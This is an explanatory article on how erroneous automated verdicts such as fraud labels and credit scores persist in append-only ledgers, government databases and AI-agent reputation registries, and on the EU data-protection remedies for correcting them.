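# Permanent records of automated verdicts and how their errors can be corrected

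## What is a permanent record of an automated verdict?

A *verdict* is any classification that an automated system attaches to a person, an account or an item of content. For example, a bank's software marks a payment as suspicious, a platform's software marks a photograph as a prohibited image, or a lender's software marks an applicant as a bad risk. Many verdicts last a few seconds and are not recorded. Others go into a record that several organisations consult for years, and some of these records are designed so that no one can change an earlier entry unnoticed. Classifiers make mistakes, and a person with a false verdict in such a record cannot simply have it overwritten.

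The *issuer* is the organisation whose system produced the verdict and wrote it to the record. A *relying party* is anyone who reads the verdict and acts on it, such as a lender, a platform or an employer.

In an invented example, Ana uses her account with a payment company to collect money for a school trip. Over a weekend, thirty parents, most of them strangers to her, each pay the same sum into the account, and on Monday she sends the total to a coach firm. The company runs a classifier, a program that sorts new cases by patterns it has extracted from old ones. It labels Ana's account "probable fraud" because many small payments in and one large payment out resemble the activity of an account that passes on stolen money. The company's software then writes the label to a ledger it shares with eleven other companies, including lenders, online marketplaces and a staffing agency. Ana has done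 nothing wrong, but any of the eleven can now look up her account and find the label.

### From data to decision

Four things lie between the parents' payments and any harm to Ana. The *input data* are the amounts, times and account numbers that the classifier uses. The *verdict* is the classifier's output, "probable fraud". The *record* is the ledger entry that holds the verdict, the account number, the date and the issuer's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The *decision* is what a relying party does after reading the entry, such as a lender refusing Ana a loan. Any one of the four can be wrong even if each of the others was produced correctly from what came before it.

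Suppose a clerk at another bank mistypes an account number and so reports Ana's account, instead of a thief's, as the destination of stolen money. The classifier's verdict is then reasonable given the data, the ledger records it accurately, and the lender follows a reasonable policy, so only the input is wrong. In Ana's actual case, the input is correct, since every payment happened as the data describe, and the error is in the classification. Or the classifier might clear Ana, but a programming error might attach the next customer's label to her account, making the record false even though the verdict was correct. Finally, suppose a thief really did take over the account of another customer, Ben. "Probable fraud" is a fair verdict on that account, and the entry is accurate. If the staffing agency reads it as proof that Ben is a criminal and drops his application, only the agency has made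 a mistake.

The wording of the entry affects how easily that last mistake happens. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to record an AI system's statistically informed guess about someone as a guess, and to note which system produced it. An entry that leaves out the word "probable" presents the guess as fact.

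Evidence about one step in carrying out an automated verdict does not establish the next. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a technical protocol for recording what AI systems decide, therefore uses separate kinds of record for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the action someone takes and the effect someone observes. Proof that a system decided to block a payment does not show that anyone blocked it, and proof that someone blocked it does not show that the decision was correct.

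### How an append-only record works

An *append-only record* lets people add entries, but nobody can change or remove earlier ones without detection. Such a record usually relies on a *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from data and that changes if the data change. In a toy version simple enough to work out by hand, you get an entry's fingerprint by counting the letters in its text, adding the previous entry's fingerprint, multiplying the sum by seven and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as the previous fingerprint.

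| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana probable fraud | 00 | 12 |
| 2 | Ben cleared | 12 | 54 |
| 3 | Carla probable fraud | 54 | 04 |

Entry 1 has sixteen letters, and sixteen times seven is 112, so its fingerprint is the last two digits, 12. Entry 2 has ten letters, and ten plus 12, times seven, is 154, which gives 54. If someone changes entry 1 to "Ana cleared", which has ten letters, its fingerprint becomes 70. Entry 2 still contains 12, so anyone who repeats the sums will notice the mismatch. The forger can write 70 into entry 2, but that changes its fingerprint from 54 to 60, and entry 3 still contains 54. Repairing entry 3 in turn changes its fingerprint from 04 to 46. Changing one entry therefore changes every later one, and anyone who wrote down the old final number, 04, can tell that something in the history is different.

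The toy rule is easy to defeat. "Ana cleared" and "Ben cleared" both have ten letters, so a forger could swap one name for the other without changing any fingerprint. Real hash functions make such swaps impractical. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the American standards agency NIST, describes SHA-256, which many blockchains use and which produces fingerprints of 64 characters. Even the smallest change in the input gives an unrelated output. The fingerprint of "1" begins 6b86b273, for example, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Some texts must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible texts than fingerprints, but NIST calculated that the entire Bitcoin network at its 2015 speed would have needed about 36 trillion years to find such a pair.

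A permanent record doesn't require a network. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small program that keeps a hash-linked log of AI-assisted decisions in a single file. Nakrani altered newly built logs 500 times in each of four ways (editing an entry, swapping two, deleting one, and inserting a forged one), and the program's check caught all 2,000 alterations. Writing an entry took about 22 microseconds and checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds, so any company could keep this kind of record.

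A single file has one serious weakness, which Nakrani concedes. Whoever controls the storage can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, as the forger did above, and the altered log will pass the check. Only an outsider who kept the old final hash can detect the change. One defence is to publish that hash somewhere the record keeper cannot alter it. The company Surety, which has run a chain of hashes since 1995, does this in print. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of one of its hashes in the *New York Times*.

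The other defence is to give many parties a copy. A *blockchain* is an append-only record copied across many computers, which agree by fixed rules on each new block of entries. Each block's header contains a hash of the block's entries and a hash of the previous block's header, so the blocks form the same kind of chain as the three lines in the table. Each computer, or node, checks a new block before adding it to its own copy. In Bitcoin, where anyone may take part, nodes compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner publishes the next block. A ledger shared by known companies doesn't need this contest, because an owner or a consortium chooses who can publish and can expel them. Ana's ledger works this way. If the payment company edits her entry in its own copy, that copy will no longer match the other eleven.

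The arithmetic shows only whether an entry has changed since it was written, not whether it was true. The chain that holds "Ana probable fraud" verifies whether or not Ana committed fraud. Yaga and colleagues note that a blockchain may offer no way to determine whether what a person or a sensor enters reflects real events, and Abak points out that a producer with a valid signing key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed falsehood, or leave events out. A correct format doesn't show that an entry is true either. The automatic format check in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), an analysis of what a record of a contested decision should preserve, caught only missing fields and accepted records with almost no content.

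### What "immutable" means

Blockchains are designed so that changes are detected, though promoters often call them immutable, which wrongly suggests that change is impossible. *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national data protection regulators sit, also describes the property as the detection of changes. *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024), from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, describes immutability as a goal of some designers rather than a property of the technology. It notes that participants can agree to delete a block, a majority can recalculate the hashes, nodes discard old blocks to save space, and whole projects have shut down and their data has been lost. Yaga and colleagues add that the owner or consortium of a ledger with controlled membership can replace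 any number of blocks by legitimate means. The twelve companies could in principle do this for Ana if all of them, or enough of them, cooperated.

For the person recorded, the cryptography may matter less than it seems. In an ordinary database, an administrator can change an entry with one command, and no hash check will fail. But if the owner's policy forbids the change and the person recorded can't compel it, the entry is as permanent for that person as one on a blockchain. Such policies are common, often for good reasons. The ICO gives the example of a misdiagnosis that stays in a patient's file after doctors have corrected it, because it explains the treatment the patient received. The ICO also allows British police to keep accurate records of allegations that turned out to be unfounded. Hash-linking additionally prevents a sympathetic administrator from secretly making an exception to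 the policy.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which introduced linked hashes, starts from the laboratory notebook. Inventors who might have to prove when they had an idea write in bound books with numbered, sewn-in pages, so that a missing or substituted page is noticeable. A digital file can be changed without leaving such a trace. A trusted company could keep a dated copy of every document, but it might make errors or collude with a client. In the paper's solution, the company issues certificates that each contain data from the one before, so it cannot insert a document into last year's sequence without contradicting certificates that other clients already hold.

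In Ana's case the untrustworthy party might be the payment company. Suppose it freezes her account, she misses her rent, and it later discovers its mistake. With an ordinary database, it could replace the label with "cleared" and deny that it ever accused her. A shared append-only ledger would prevent this, so the entry that damages her reputation is also her best evidence against the company. A regulator also needs the errors to stay on record to count how often the classifier fails. And permanence protects other people from a real fraudster whose friend in the issuer's office could otherwise erase the label. It is hard to design a record that blocks dishonest changes but allows honest ones, because any change to an entry alters its hash, whether the change is honest or not.

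### Four kinds of error

Errors in verdicts differ in what would put them right, and four kinds cover most cases.

The first is the *wrong person*, where the verdict may be sound but belongs to somebody else. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a university that could not keep apart the personnel records of two employees with the same name. One of them eventually made a formal demand for the data, and to answer it the university had to separate the records, as the employee had wanted from the start. The firm also warns against comparing sets of data without a way to record false matches. Otherwise, the same mistake can return with the next comparison.

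In the second kind, *wrong input*, the system has the right person but false facts, like the mistyped report in the variation on Ana's case. In the third, *wrong classification*, which is what happened to Ana, the system has the right person and the right facts but reaches the wrong conclusion. This tends to be harder to demonstrate, because a false input contradicts something outside the system, such as a bank statement, whereas a false conclusion may contradict only what Ana intended. Health records contain both kinds of error. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* lists, among the things patients ask to have corrected, a wrong date of birth and an initial diagnosis with which the patient disagrees. A birth certificate is enough to settle the date of birth, but a clinician has to reconsider the diagnosis.

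The last kind is the verdict that was *right once but is out of date*. Ben's account was in a thief's hands in March, and in April he recovered it and changed his password, yet a lender who looks him up in December finds "probable fraud". Append-only records are especially prone to this problem because they keep old entries by design. Whether an entry is still accurate depends largely on whether it is presented as a record of the past or as a current fact. "On 3 March the classifier labelled this account probable fraud" remains true, while "this account is probably fraudulent" became false in April. The ICO makes the same distinction for a person who moves from London to Manchester. A record that they once lived in London remains accurate, provided that it is clearly historical. English judges have accepted that data can become inaccurate in this way. In a judgment quoted by the data protection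 blog Information Rights and Wrongs, accuracy is judged on the facts when the claimant seeks a remedy, whether or not the data were accurate when first published.

### Four remedies

Someone in Ana's position can ask for several different things that people commonly call "getting it fixed". To *challenge* a verdict is to ask somebody to review and change it. A challenge changes nothing by itself, but it may lead to any of the other three remedies or to a refusal.

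To *amend* a record is to replace its wrong content with the right content. European data protection law gives people a right to this, called *rectification*, which covers correcting inaccurate personal data and completing incomplete data. The ICO gives the example of a criminal record that lists grievous bodily harm when the conviction was for the lesser offence of actual bodily harm. In an ordinary database, the keeper only has to overwrite the entry.

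Entries in an append-only record cannot be overwritten, so the nearest equivalent is to *mark as wrong*. The issuer adds a *cancelling entry*, which states that an earlier entry is withdrawn or replaced, and the earlier entry stays visible. For Ana, the ledger would then hold "probable fraud" and, perhaps hundreds of blocks later, "the label on this account was a mistake". European regulators accept this as rectification in some cases, and it preserves her evidence. However, it works only if every relying party reads as far as the second entry, because a lender whose software stops at the first match will keep refusing her.

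To *erase* data is to remove them or to make it impossible to link them to a person. The second option matters for blockchains, where an entry may have to stay so that the chain still verifies. A designer who foresees this problem can use *off-chain storage*, which keeps the data in an ordinary database, where they can be deleted, and puts only a fingerprint or reference on the blockchain. Ana's ledger instead stores her account number and label in the block itself, in twelve copies.

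The right remedy depends on the error. Ben's verdict was once correct, so marking it "wrong" would be false. He needs a dated entry saying that his account is secure again. Someone with a namesake's fraud on their file has a strong case for erasure, because a cancelling entry may still leave their name beside a crime that has nothing to do with them. Ana wants lenders to stop seeing the label, but if she sues the payment company, she will want to show the court that it was there.

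## Where are automated verdicts recorded, and how many errors build up?

Ana's ledger is invented, but real records share some of its features. Some are on public blockchains, some are private logs, and others are public databases, such as the EU's database of platforms' content-moderation decisions. Two that harmed many thousands of people were ordinary government databases. How long a wrong verdict lasts depends largely on who writes the entries, who reads them and who can withdraw them.

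### Ethereum's registries of AI agents

Ethereum is a public blockchain that can also run small programs called smart contracts. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard set of these contracts for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, for example by buying data or booking a service. The contracts let an agent look up another agent whose owner it knows nothing about. Owners list their agents in the Identity Registry, and clients score the agents' work in the Reputation Registry. Independent checkers, who might run a task again to see whether the result holds, are supposed to post their verdicts in the Validation Registry. ERC-8004 records verdicts on AI agents, not people, so a false entry means lost business for the agent's owner rather than a person being marked as a fraud.

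Almost any wallet, meaning an account controlled with a secret key, can post a score to the Reputation Registry. The contract rejects scores only from the agent's owner and authorised operators. Each score can include two free-text tags and a link to a file of evidence. Anyone can read the scores, and so can other smart contracts.

There are two ways to answer a false score. The client who posted it can revoke it, which flags the score without deleting it and removes it from the registry's built-in average. Anyone else, including the agent's owner, can only append a response. The specification on the Ethereum site gives the examples of an agent showing that it paid a refund and a data service tagging a score as spam. Responses do not affect the average, so a program that reads only the average will miss them. If the client refuses to revoke the score, or has thrown away the key to the wallet,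 the score stays in the average.

For validation, by contrast, the same specification lets only the checker named in the owner's request answer it. That checker can answer repeatedly, so it can replace its own earlier verdict. In the spring of 2026, this was not yet possible on the main networks because no one had deployed the Validation Registry there.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied how people use the other two registries. They collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, together with the linked files, transaction fees and payments to agents. Owners had registered 173,473 agents by then, and clients had posted about 155,000 scores.

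| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores posted | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one score | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Scores with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Scored agents with no score left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
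| Median fee for posting one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers with a common source. A common source is evidence that one operator controls many identities (a *Sybil* attack), though two honest strangers can share a first funder. The largest groups also reviewed long series of agents with the same few scores and the same tags, which supports the suspicion.

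One false score can move an agent's average to almost any value, because the contract accepts almost any number as a score. An earlier version of the specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer, but the deployed contracts impose neither condition. If an agent has *n* scores averaging *m*, an attacker can change the average to *t* with a single score of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. For example, an attacker could lower the average of an agent with nine scores of 100 to 50 by submitting a score of 10 × 50 − 9 × 100, or −400. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

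A careful reader can avoid the simplest version of this attack, because the contract's average function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose scores it wants. The specification also warns against averaging everyone's scores. Each reader therefore has to correct for manipulation by knowing which reviewers to trust. On two of the three blockchains, most scored agents would have no scores left once a reader excluded the flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that manipulated scores had caused anyone a financial loss, and many entries may have had no readers. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, reports that about 95% of registered agents on Ethereum had no reviewer up to 9 June 2026.

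People leave traces in these registries when they review agents. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal to extend the standard, points out that the reviewer's wallet address is published permanently with each score and the agent it rates, so anyone can reconstruct who dealt with whom.

### Logs of what AI systems decide

Companies also keep private logs of the decisions their AI systems make. Formats for these logs include the hash-linked file that Nakrani tested and Abak's AIREP. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) examined a system that stands between an AI agent and its tools. Each time the agent tries to send an e-mail or query a database, the system allows the action, denies it or asks for human approval, and adds its decision to a hash chain. Only the system writes to this log, but the company that runs it reads the log and may have to show it to an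 auditor, a customer or a regulator.

Shaw tested whether such a log is complete. The hashes cannot show this, because the remaining chain still verifies if a crash destroys the newest entries. The system therefore saves each decision before it answers the agent, and gives no decision if it cannot save it. Shaw broke its components in 13 ways, including crashes, a cut network and full storage, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and no decision that the agent received was missing from the log. In a weakened version, whose database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, five runs lost seven decisions, and every chain still verified. The tests covered only one design, running on one laptop.

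The same gap could undo a correction. The three-line ledger in the toy example ended with the fingerprint 04. Suppose the issuer adds a fourth entry, "Ana cleared", with ten letters and a fingerprint of 98. If the log has only one copy and a crash destroys that entry, the first three lines still verify, and the log again lists Ana as "probable fraud". Only someone who had already recorded the fingerprint 98 could tell that an entry was missing.

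Schrock (2026) observes that developers are defining signed records of agents' actions faster than ways to retract them. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, Schrock's draft for internet engineers, proposes a separate signed statement that a particular authorisation no longer holds. A reader can check this statement offline.

### The logging duties of the EU AI Act

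In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this logging compulsory. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that, according to the National Law Review, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

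Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. It also requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. None of the three articles requires a tamper-evident log or gives the people recorded a way to change an entry. If six months suits the system's purpose, a bank could comply with an ordinary database that deletes each entry after six months, or with a hash chain that it keeps for decades if data protection law permits.

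None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

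### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, ran a fraud list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) from 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020. The most detailed account is *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The regulator analysed a copy of the whole database and counted 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people and some 30,000 entrepreneurs. The oldest entries dated from 2000 because the tax authority had carried over the contents of an earlier system.

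Many of the verdicts that staff entered came from software. Until early 2018, the authority uploaded in bulk every income tax return that its selection rules had flagged as possible fraud, for example because of irregular deductions for care or study costs. Employees checked those returns by hand. Other entries came from anonymous tips, the police and municipalities.

Employees consulted the list when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, and debt collectors and the authority's criminal investigators also used it. Three models that looked for risky VAT returns counted a person's presence on the list as a warning sign, so a suspicion from one program became input for another. Whenever an employee added an entry, the application also displayed how many times that person's citizen number already appeared. An internal assessment explained that one tip meant nothing but two could justify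 an investigation, which means that two unfounded entries could be enough to start one.

FSV was not an append-only record, since senior staff could delete entries, but the regulator found that entries stayed once made. Two of the three divisions that filled the list used it only to note suspicions and usually did not add what an investigation had found, so a suspicion that staff had examined and rejected often remained on the list. Most of the people recorded couldn't ask for removal because they didn't know the list existed, even when the authority questioned them because of an entry. For about 100,000 entries from older systems, the authority could no longer trace the original reason. Roughly 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud. The authority also did not log who viewed, changed or exported an entry, so the list lacked the evidence that makes a permanent record useful.

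It is hard to say how many entries were false, since the fields for recording a fine or a correction were mostly empty. In the confidential version of its report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) noted that 46.9% of the entries in the largest table had the "fraud" box ticked. The regulator established that the tax office had in some cases called a person a fraudster without a thorough investigation. Its chairman said that 270,000 people were on the list and that they were "often wrongly labeled as fraudsters" (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

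In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) divides the fine among six violations, including €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete information and €250,000 for keeping data far too long. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded in its decision that the minister disputed none of the facts. In March 2026 the tax authority was still under intensified supervision, according to the regulator's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

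### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency has better figures on its errors because it eventually reviewed its cases. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what unemployed people had reported with their employers' records. Until August 2015, the software could issue a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case. It sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and failing to answer could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when collection began. After the deadline, only the agency could withdraw the finding.

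After claimants sued, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. Late in 2016 it reported that it had found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 fully automated findings, of which 85% were wrong, and 22,589 in which an employee had played some part, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 false findings had built up in less than two years. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, lasted until October 2022, when the state agreed to pay $20 million.

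The 93% is the share of MiDAS's fraud findings that were wrong, not its error rate across everyone it checked. If few of the people a system checks have committed fraud, it can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong in most of its accusations.

### How wrong labels accumulate

A hypothetical screening system checks 1,000,000 people a year, of whom 5,000 belong to the category it looks for. It correctly labels 90% of them, or 4,500 people. It also wrongly labels 1% of the other 995,000, or 9,950 people. Of the 14,450 people it labels, 69% do not belong to the category.

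Now suppose that 10% of the wrongly labelled people challenge their label and that 80% of the challengers win. Then 995 people challenge, 796 of them win, and 9,154 wrong labels remain. If the system screens a new million people every year and uncorrected labels never expire, the record holds 45,770 wrong labels after five years (5 × 9,154). If every label expires after two years, the record never holds more than 18,308 wrong labels (2 × 9,154).

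As a formula, the number of wrong labels left after each year is

(people screened − people in the category) × false-positive rate × (1 − challenge rate × success rate).

The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, that no correctly labelled person gets a label removed, and that every relying party applies a correction at once. The last assumption is optimistic. The rates are invented, unlike the error rates that researchers have measured in American credit files, but changing one rate while holding the others fixed shows how much it matters.

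| Changed assumption | Wrong labels after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 45,770 |
| False-positive rate 0.5% instead of 1% | 22,885 |
| False-positive rate 2% instead of 1% | 91,540 |
| 20% of the wrongly labelled challenge, instead of 10% | 41,790 |
| Every challenger wins, instead of 80% | 44,775 |
| Detection rate 100% instead of 90% | 45,770 |
| 10,000 people in the category instead of 5,000 | 45,540 |
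| Labels expire after two years | 18,308 |

The number of wrong labels added each year is proportional to both the false-positive rate and the number of innocent people screened. The total stops growing only if labels expire. After ten years, the permanent record would hold 91,540 wrong labels, and the record with a two-year limit would hold 18,308. A better detection rate, which a vendor may well advertise first, would not change either total.

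The 10% who challenge their labels reduce the five-year total by only 8%, from the 49,750 it would reach with no challenges, which was in effect the situation of most people on the Dutch list. Challenges would reduce the total as much as halving the false-positive rate only if more than two thirds of the wrongly labelled people made them. Even if all of them did, a fifth would lose, leaving 9,950 wrong labels after five years. The issuer could reach the same figure without waiting for complaints by re-examining every label and catching 80% of the mistakes. Michigan's review worked this way and corrected tens of thousands of findings.

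Expiry also removes correct labels. After five years, the permanent record holds 22,500 correct labels, while the record with a two-year limit holds only 9,000. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what the label is for. A lender may not need a four-year-old suspicion, but a bank that knows of a persistent thief would want to keep the label.

If software screens the same million people every year, as a tax authority does, and its mistakes fall at random, about 44,900 different people would end up with a wrong label, instead of 45,770. But software given the same unusual but innocent facts each year will probably make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the same 9,950 people get a new wrong label every year. Far fewer people are affected, but after five years most of them have five entries against their name. On a list like FSV, where a second entry could prompt an investigation,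 they would look like the worst offenders.

The totals also leave out labels that were once right but are now out of date. Suppose a fifth of the correctly labelled people still in the category leave it each year, as Ben's account did when he recovered it from the thief. After five years, about 7,370 of the 22,500 labels that were correct when issued would be out of date. With a two-year limit, the number would be 900.

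## When does the law treat an automated verdict as inaccurate?

A fraud label on an innocent person is a mistake in the everyday sense, but European data protection law does not necessarily treat it as *inaccurate*, and the right to a correction depends on whether it does. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It protects *personal data*, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The payment company is the controller of the label it wrote about Ana, and a lender that looks up the label is the controller of its own use of it.

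A verdict about Ana is personal data even though she never supplied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that personal data include opinions and assessments. Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for a copy of his script. The institute refused, and Ireland's data protection commissioner told him that exam scripts were not generally personal data. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also treats credit scores as personal data, whether or not they are accurate, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers marketing and data law.

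### Ana's rights, in the order she would use them

Ana first uses her right of access under Article 15 to ask the payment company whether it holds data about her. The company normally has a month to send her a copy, free of charge. It must also tell her why it uses the data and who has received them, which is how she could discover the ledger. If the label counts as an automated decision under Article 22, the company must add "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies can refuse abusive requests, and in March 2026 the CJEU ruled that a request may be abusive if its sole purpose is to obtain compensation for a GDPR breach, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. Ana's purpose is to check and correct a label, which is what the right is for.

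Under the accuracy principle in Article 5, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate in view of the purposes for which it uses them. Silva Gomes (2025) explains in *Data subject rights in the era of AI* that this duty arises once the controller becomes aware of the error, even if nobody has complained. A company that learns that its classifier has mislabelled a group of customers therefore can't wait for each of them to complain before it acts.

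Article 16 of the GDPR, the right to rectification, lets Ana enforce the accuracy principle herself. If the data are incomplete, she can have her own statement added. The GDPR does not define "accurate".

Once Ana disputes the label's accuracy, Article 18 lets her demand that the company *restrict* the label while checking it. The company may store the label but use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. She doesn't have to prove the error first, so a restriction could help her sooner than a correction, which matters if she needs the loan this month. But the label stays visible in twelve copies of the ledger. The company would have to add an entry marking it as disputed, and the other eleven companies would have to respect that entry. The company must tell recipients about a restriction, just as it must for a correction.

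Article 22 forbids decisions that software takes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. Ana can do this without showing that any data are inaccurate. But a successful contest changes only the decision. If an employee at one lender overrules the software and grants her a loan, the label stays in the ledger, where the next lender can find it. Article 17, on erasure, sets the conditions for having the label removed.

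### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if the company that produces a verdict and the company that acts on it could each blame the other. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the erasure of entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not have the information.

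The CJEU (2023) closed this gap. In that case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low, so the judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. A credit bureau in this position needs one of the three exceptions, and the ban applies even if nobody invokes it. By the same reasoning, if the other eleven companies turn away nearly everyone labelled "probable fraud", the payment company could be making an automated decision whenever it writes that label. It would then struggle to argue that its contract with Ana made it necessary to warn a staffing agency about her. If the other companies treat the label as one small factor among many, writing it is probably not an automated decision.

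The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in an Austrian case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the bureau later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The bureau told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. A Vienna court doubted that this was the calculation behind the refusal and appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her input data, the formula, the value the bureau had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check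 the explanation.

The CJEU did not go that far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but it held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. Ana, for example, might learn that the label would not have appeared if the thirty payments had arrived over two months, and she would then know what she has to explain. If the bureau had a second, less favourable profile of CK, she could demand a copy of it, and the bureau had to explain why the two differed. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

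Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited these rights in two judgments on 11 June 2026. In one, a man wanted to see the statistics behind his credit score and argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. PPC Land reports that the court rejected this argument, holding that the score was his personal data but general macroeconomic statistics were not. By the same reasoning, if Ana's classifier relied on the fraud rate in her district, she could correct her address but not the rate, even if the rate was wrong. The court left open whether a bureau must reveal such statistics when it explains the logic behind a score.

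In the other judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) dealt with explanations. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. A lower court found that he had a right to an explanation because the retailer's software could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The higher court overturned this because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a decision about the man based on his score, and the mere possibility was not enough. A person in Austria who finds a label before any lender acts on it can therefore obtain the label but perhaps not an explanation, even though a correction at that point could still prevent the harm.

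### Can a prediction be inaccurate?

Suppose the payment company has sent Ana the label and the list of payments, and every payment is correct. When she asks for rectification, the company replies that the label accurately records what its classifier concluded. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how one reads the entry, because similar statements can need quite different evidence to refute them.

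| Statement | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Thirty people each paid Ana's account the same sum | A bank statement |
| The classifier labelled Ana's account "probable fraud" | A log of the classifier's output |
| Ana is a probable fraudster | Evidence of what Ana did, or evidence that most people with this label are innocent |
| Ana has a 72% fraud risk | Evidence that people with this score commit fraud much more or less often than 72% of the time |

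The percentage is the hardest for Ana to attack. Scoring assumes that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics, which is how the CJEU described SCHUFA's scoring. Suppose the classifier gave 1,000 accounts a score of 72%, and investigators later found fraud in 720 of them. The score was right, even though 280 of the people who received it were innocent. Ana could prove that she is one of them without showing any mistake in the calculation.

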